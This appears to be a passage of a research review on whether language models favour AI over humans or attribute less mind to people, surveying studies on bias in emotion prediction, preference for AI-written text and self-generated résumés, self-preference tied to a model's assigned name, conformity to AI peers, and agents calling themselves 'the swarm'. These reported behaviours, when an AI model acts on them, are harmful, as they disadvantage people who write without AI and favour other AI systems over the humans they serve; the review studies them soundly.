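| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 | 0.33 | −0.19 |

The gap is measured in standard deviations of the average predictions for the various pairs of identities. Averaging over thousands of events removes most of the variation, so a gap of 2 standard deviations may be only a small difference on the 0-to-100 scale. The gap was also much smaller in Llama-3.1-70B than in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so this bias does not necessarily grow as models improve. All four models date from 2024, so they are about two years behind the best current ones.

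The gap that Hou and colleagues found is closer to a lower rating for experience than to infrahumanization, which it doesn't measure because they combined primary and secondary emotions.

People have this bias too, so a model playing a white person may be predicting, perhaps correctly, how such a person would judge a Black person's sadness. This could do real harm if a hospital or court relied on the prediction, but it doesn't show how an AI regards humans in general. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) warns that agents with similar assigned personalities may adopt one another's views and so spread falsehoods, but this doesn't show how an AI regards humans either.

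### Preference for AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, tested whether models favour AI over humans. They based the study on experiments in which employers receive identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. For each of 109 products, a model read two descriptions, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and recommended which product to buy. In a second experiment, it read two abstracts for each of 100 scientific papers and chose which to include in a literature review. Nothing in the text identified the writer. The final version of the study appeared in 2025 as *AI–AI bias*.

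The table shows how often each chooser picked the item that GPT-4 had described.

| Chooser | Products | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 70% |
| Llama-3-70B | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 53% | 52% |
| Human research assistants | 28% | 60% |

The human choices help test whether GPT-4 simply writes better descriptions. That could explain much of the result for papers, where people also leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, but it is less likely for products, where people preferred the human-written descriptions. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which AI prose makes a model favour whatever is being described. They call their human comparison preliminary because it relied on a small group of research assistants. Some models also tended to choose whichever item came first, but the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

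GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. A more serious problem is that models may prefer a style of writing regardless of who wrote it. If models favoured AI as a group, they should like a text more when told that an AI wrote it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports the reverse. Without labels, models chose the AI-written version of a literary passage 49.4 percent of the time, almost exactly chance. With labels, they favoured the version labelled human, whether or not a human wrote it. Swapping the labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for people. The pattern was the same with plainer labels, and even with one that credited the text to "an award-winning AI".

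Research on hiring also suggests that models favour a familiar style rather than AI writing in general. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied models that evaluate résumés. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, the models tended to favour résumés they had generated over those written by humans or competing AI systems. This bias would disadvantage applicants who write without AI, as well as those who use a different model from the one evaluating them.

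### Preference that follows a name

Models also favour their own names, but only if they have been given a name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of AI systems. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over a rival.

| How GPT-4o received the task | GPT over Claude | GPT over Gemini |
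|---|---|---|
| On the public website | 90% | 98% |
| Through a programming interface, with no stated identity | 51% | 53% |
| Through the interface, with the instruction that it was ChatGPT | 91% | 94% |
| Through the interface, with the instruction that it was the rival | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The preference disappeared when GPT-4o wasn't told which model it was, and reversed when the researchers gave it a rival's identity. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly behaved similarly, although its preference for itself over GPT almost disappeared instead of reversing. Models even favoured a made-up system called Kingo when told they were Kingo. The 72 experiments covered eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were current in 2025.

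Lehr and colleagues compare this to human self-love, but it is a strange kind, since a single false sentence can transfer it to a competitor. The finding suggests that a model's sense of which side it is on depends heavily on its instructions. It is not loyalty to AI, because the models were choosing between one AI and another.

### AI and human company

Other researchers have told models that some of their companions are AIs and others are humans. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave each model questions with one correct answer and showed it seven supposed peers all giving the same wrong answer. When the peers were not labelled as AI or human, the models switched from their own answer to the peers' answer 13.3 percent of the time.

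| How the researchers divided the peers | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
| Model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |
| Blue group and green group | 16.4% | 4.2% |

(Significance is relative to 13.3 percent.)

Models yielded more often to a wrong majority when it consisted of AIs. They discounted majorities of GPT models, and even of a group that differed from them only by a colour, but they did not significantly discount a human majority. If they regarded humans as an inferior outgroup, one would expect them to discount humans at least as much as the group with a different colour.

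Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for this. Training may have taught models to defer to people, or the models may have assumed that the unlabelled peers were human, in which case the 13.3 percent already reflected their usual response to humans. A model might also reasonably expect AI assistants to answer science questions more accurately than people. The group effects mostly faded when models reasoned step by step before answering, as many current systems do.

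Agents can identify as a group without a researcher assigning them to one. Soffer and colleagues mention an investigation which found that agents involved in an incident at the AI company Hugging Face had begun calling themselves "the swarm" or "the collective". This kind of shared identity could strengthen favouritism towards other agents, though the names alone do not show what the agents thought of people.

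In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 AI agents a task that psychologists have used since the 1970s. The researchers divided the agents into two arbitrary groups, and each agent chose among 13 ways to split points between two recipients, where giving one more meant giving the other less. When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own group. When the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism vanished and the choices moved back towards an even split. Both results held in three versions of the task, which differed in how many points one recipient lost for each point the other gained.

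Wang and colleagues think that models learn group favouritism from human writing and separately learn a norm of treating humans fairly. The experiment is consistent with this, but it measured only how agents divided points, so it can't show whether they were acting on such a norm for people's sake or had merely learned that favouring AIs over humans looks bad.

### Requests from AI agents

The most recent test is also evidence against a general preference for AI. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) asked 24 American and Chinese models for help with gaining power, such as winning a promotion that would displace someone else. Each request had two versions, one from a human and one from a user who claimed to be an AI agent.

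Models were more likely to refuse the agent, with about twice the odds of refusal for requests that would shift power and 1.4 times the odds for other requests that models tend to refuse. The bias against agents was stronger for requests to take power from one person than for requests to take it from a whole society. The bias also increased with the models' general capability for requests about power but not for the others, although the difference between these two trends was not statistically significant.

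The panel included GPT-5.6 Luna, so these results reflect current AI much better than those from GPT-4 or Llama 3. But the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and did not ask about anyone's mind. Refusing to give an AI agent power over a person may reflect training against dangerous requests rather than any regard for the person.

### Why favouritism is not dehumanization

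Even a consistent preference for AI would not amount to dehumanization. An employer who favours graduates of her old university does not doubt that other applicants have feelings. In an infrahumanization experiment with invented groups, students gave their own group more points even when they did not credit it with more human emotions. Similarly, the number of points an AI agent gives to other agents is poor evidence of how much feeling it attributes to humans.

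Favouritism could still do serious damage. If AI agents did much of the world's buying and hiring, a modest preference for AI-written offers could push people who work without AI out of the market. Laurito and colleagues call this discrimination against humans, which is a better name than dehumanization. The remedy would also differ, since a company could reduce the bias by hiding who or what wrote an offer, or by rewriting all offers in one style, without changing how its models represent human minds.

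### How much mind models attribute to humans

In the study most directly relevant to dehumanization, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate how much mind various beings and things have, from 0 to 10, and compared the ratings with those of 500 people. Adam Waytz, a co-author, helped develop the Ascent scale.

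| Rated | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.00 | – |
| Animals | 4.04 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 2.57 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 1.86 |
| The model itself | 2.17 | – |

The models rated human minds far above everything else, including themselves, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a machine that dehumanizes people. Their ratings of animals look too low, at more than two points below people's. Kim and colleagues attribute these low ratings to safety training, the stage at which developers teach a model to avoid harmful answers. They found that it lowered the ratings of animals, machines and the model itself, but had no significant effect on the ratings of humans. It also had no significant effect on the models' scores on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, so the amount of mind a model attributes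 to others can change without affecting its skill at this reasoning.

A rating of 7.00 is hard to interpret because the comparison with people's ratings covered only nonhuman things. People might not give one another a 10 either. An overall score could also hide a difference between agency and experience, such as a model thinking that humans plan well but feel little. A model could also credit people with rich feelings and give those feelings no weight, like the torturer who knows that his prisoner is in pain.

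The models were Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which were small even when they came out in 2024 and are more than two years behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Those newer systems were trained differently, and many act as agents with their own goals to complete, whereas Kim and colleagues' models only filled in a questionnaire. Researchers apparently have not yet published comparable ratings of human minds by the newest models.

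Researchers could easily run such a test by having a current model rate how well a person can plan and how much the person can feel, giving it a task it can complete faster by harming that person's interests, and then asking for the ratings again. People who imagined hurting a stranger for money saw less mind in the stranger afterwards. If a model's ratings fell similarly, this would be much better evidence of dehumanization by an AI than any preference for AI-written text. The researchers would also need to record whether the model went ahead with the harm, because the ratings alone would not show how much the person's feelings affected its decision.
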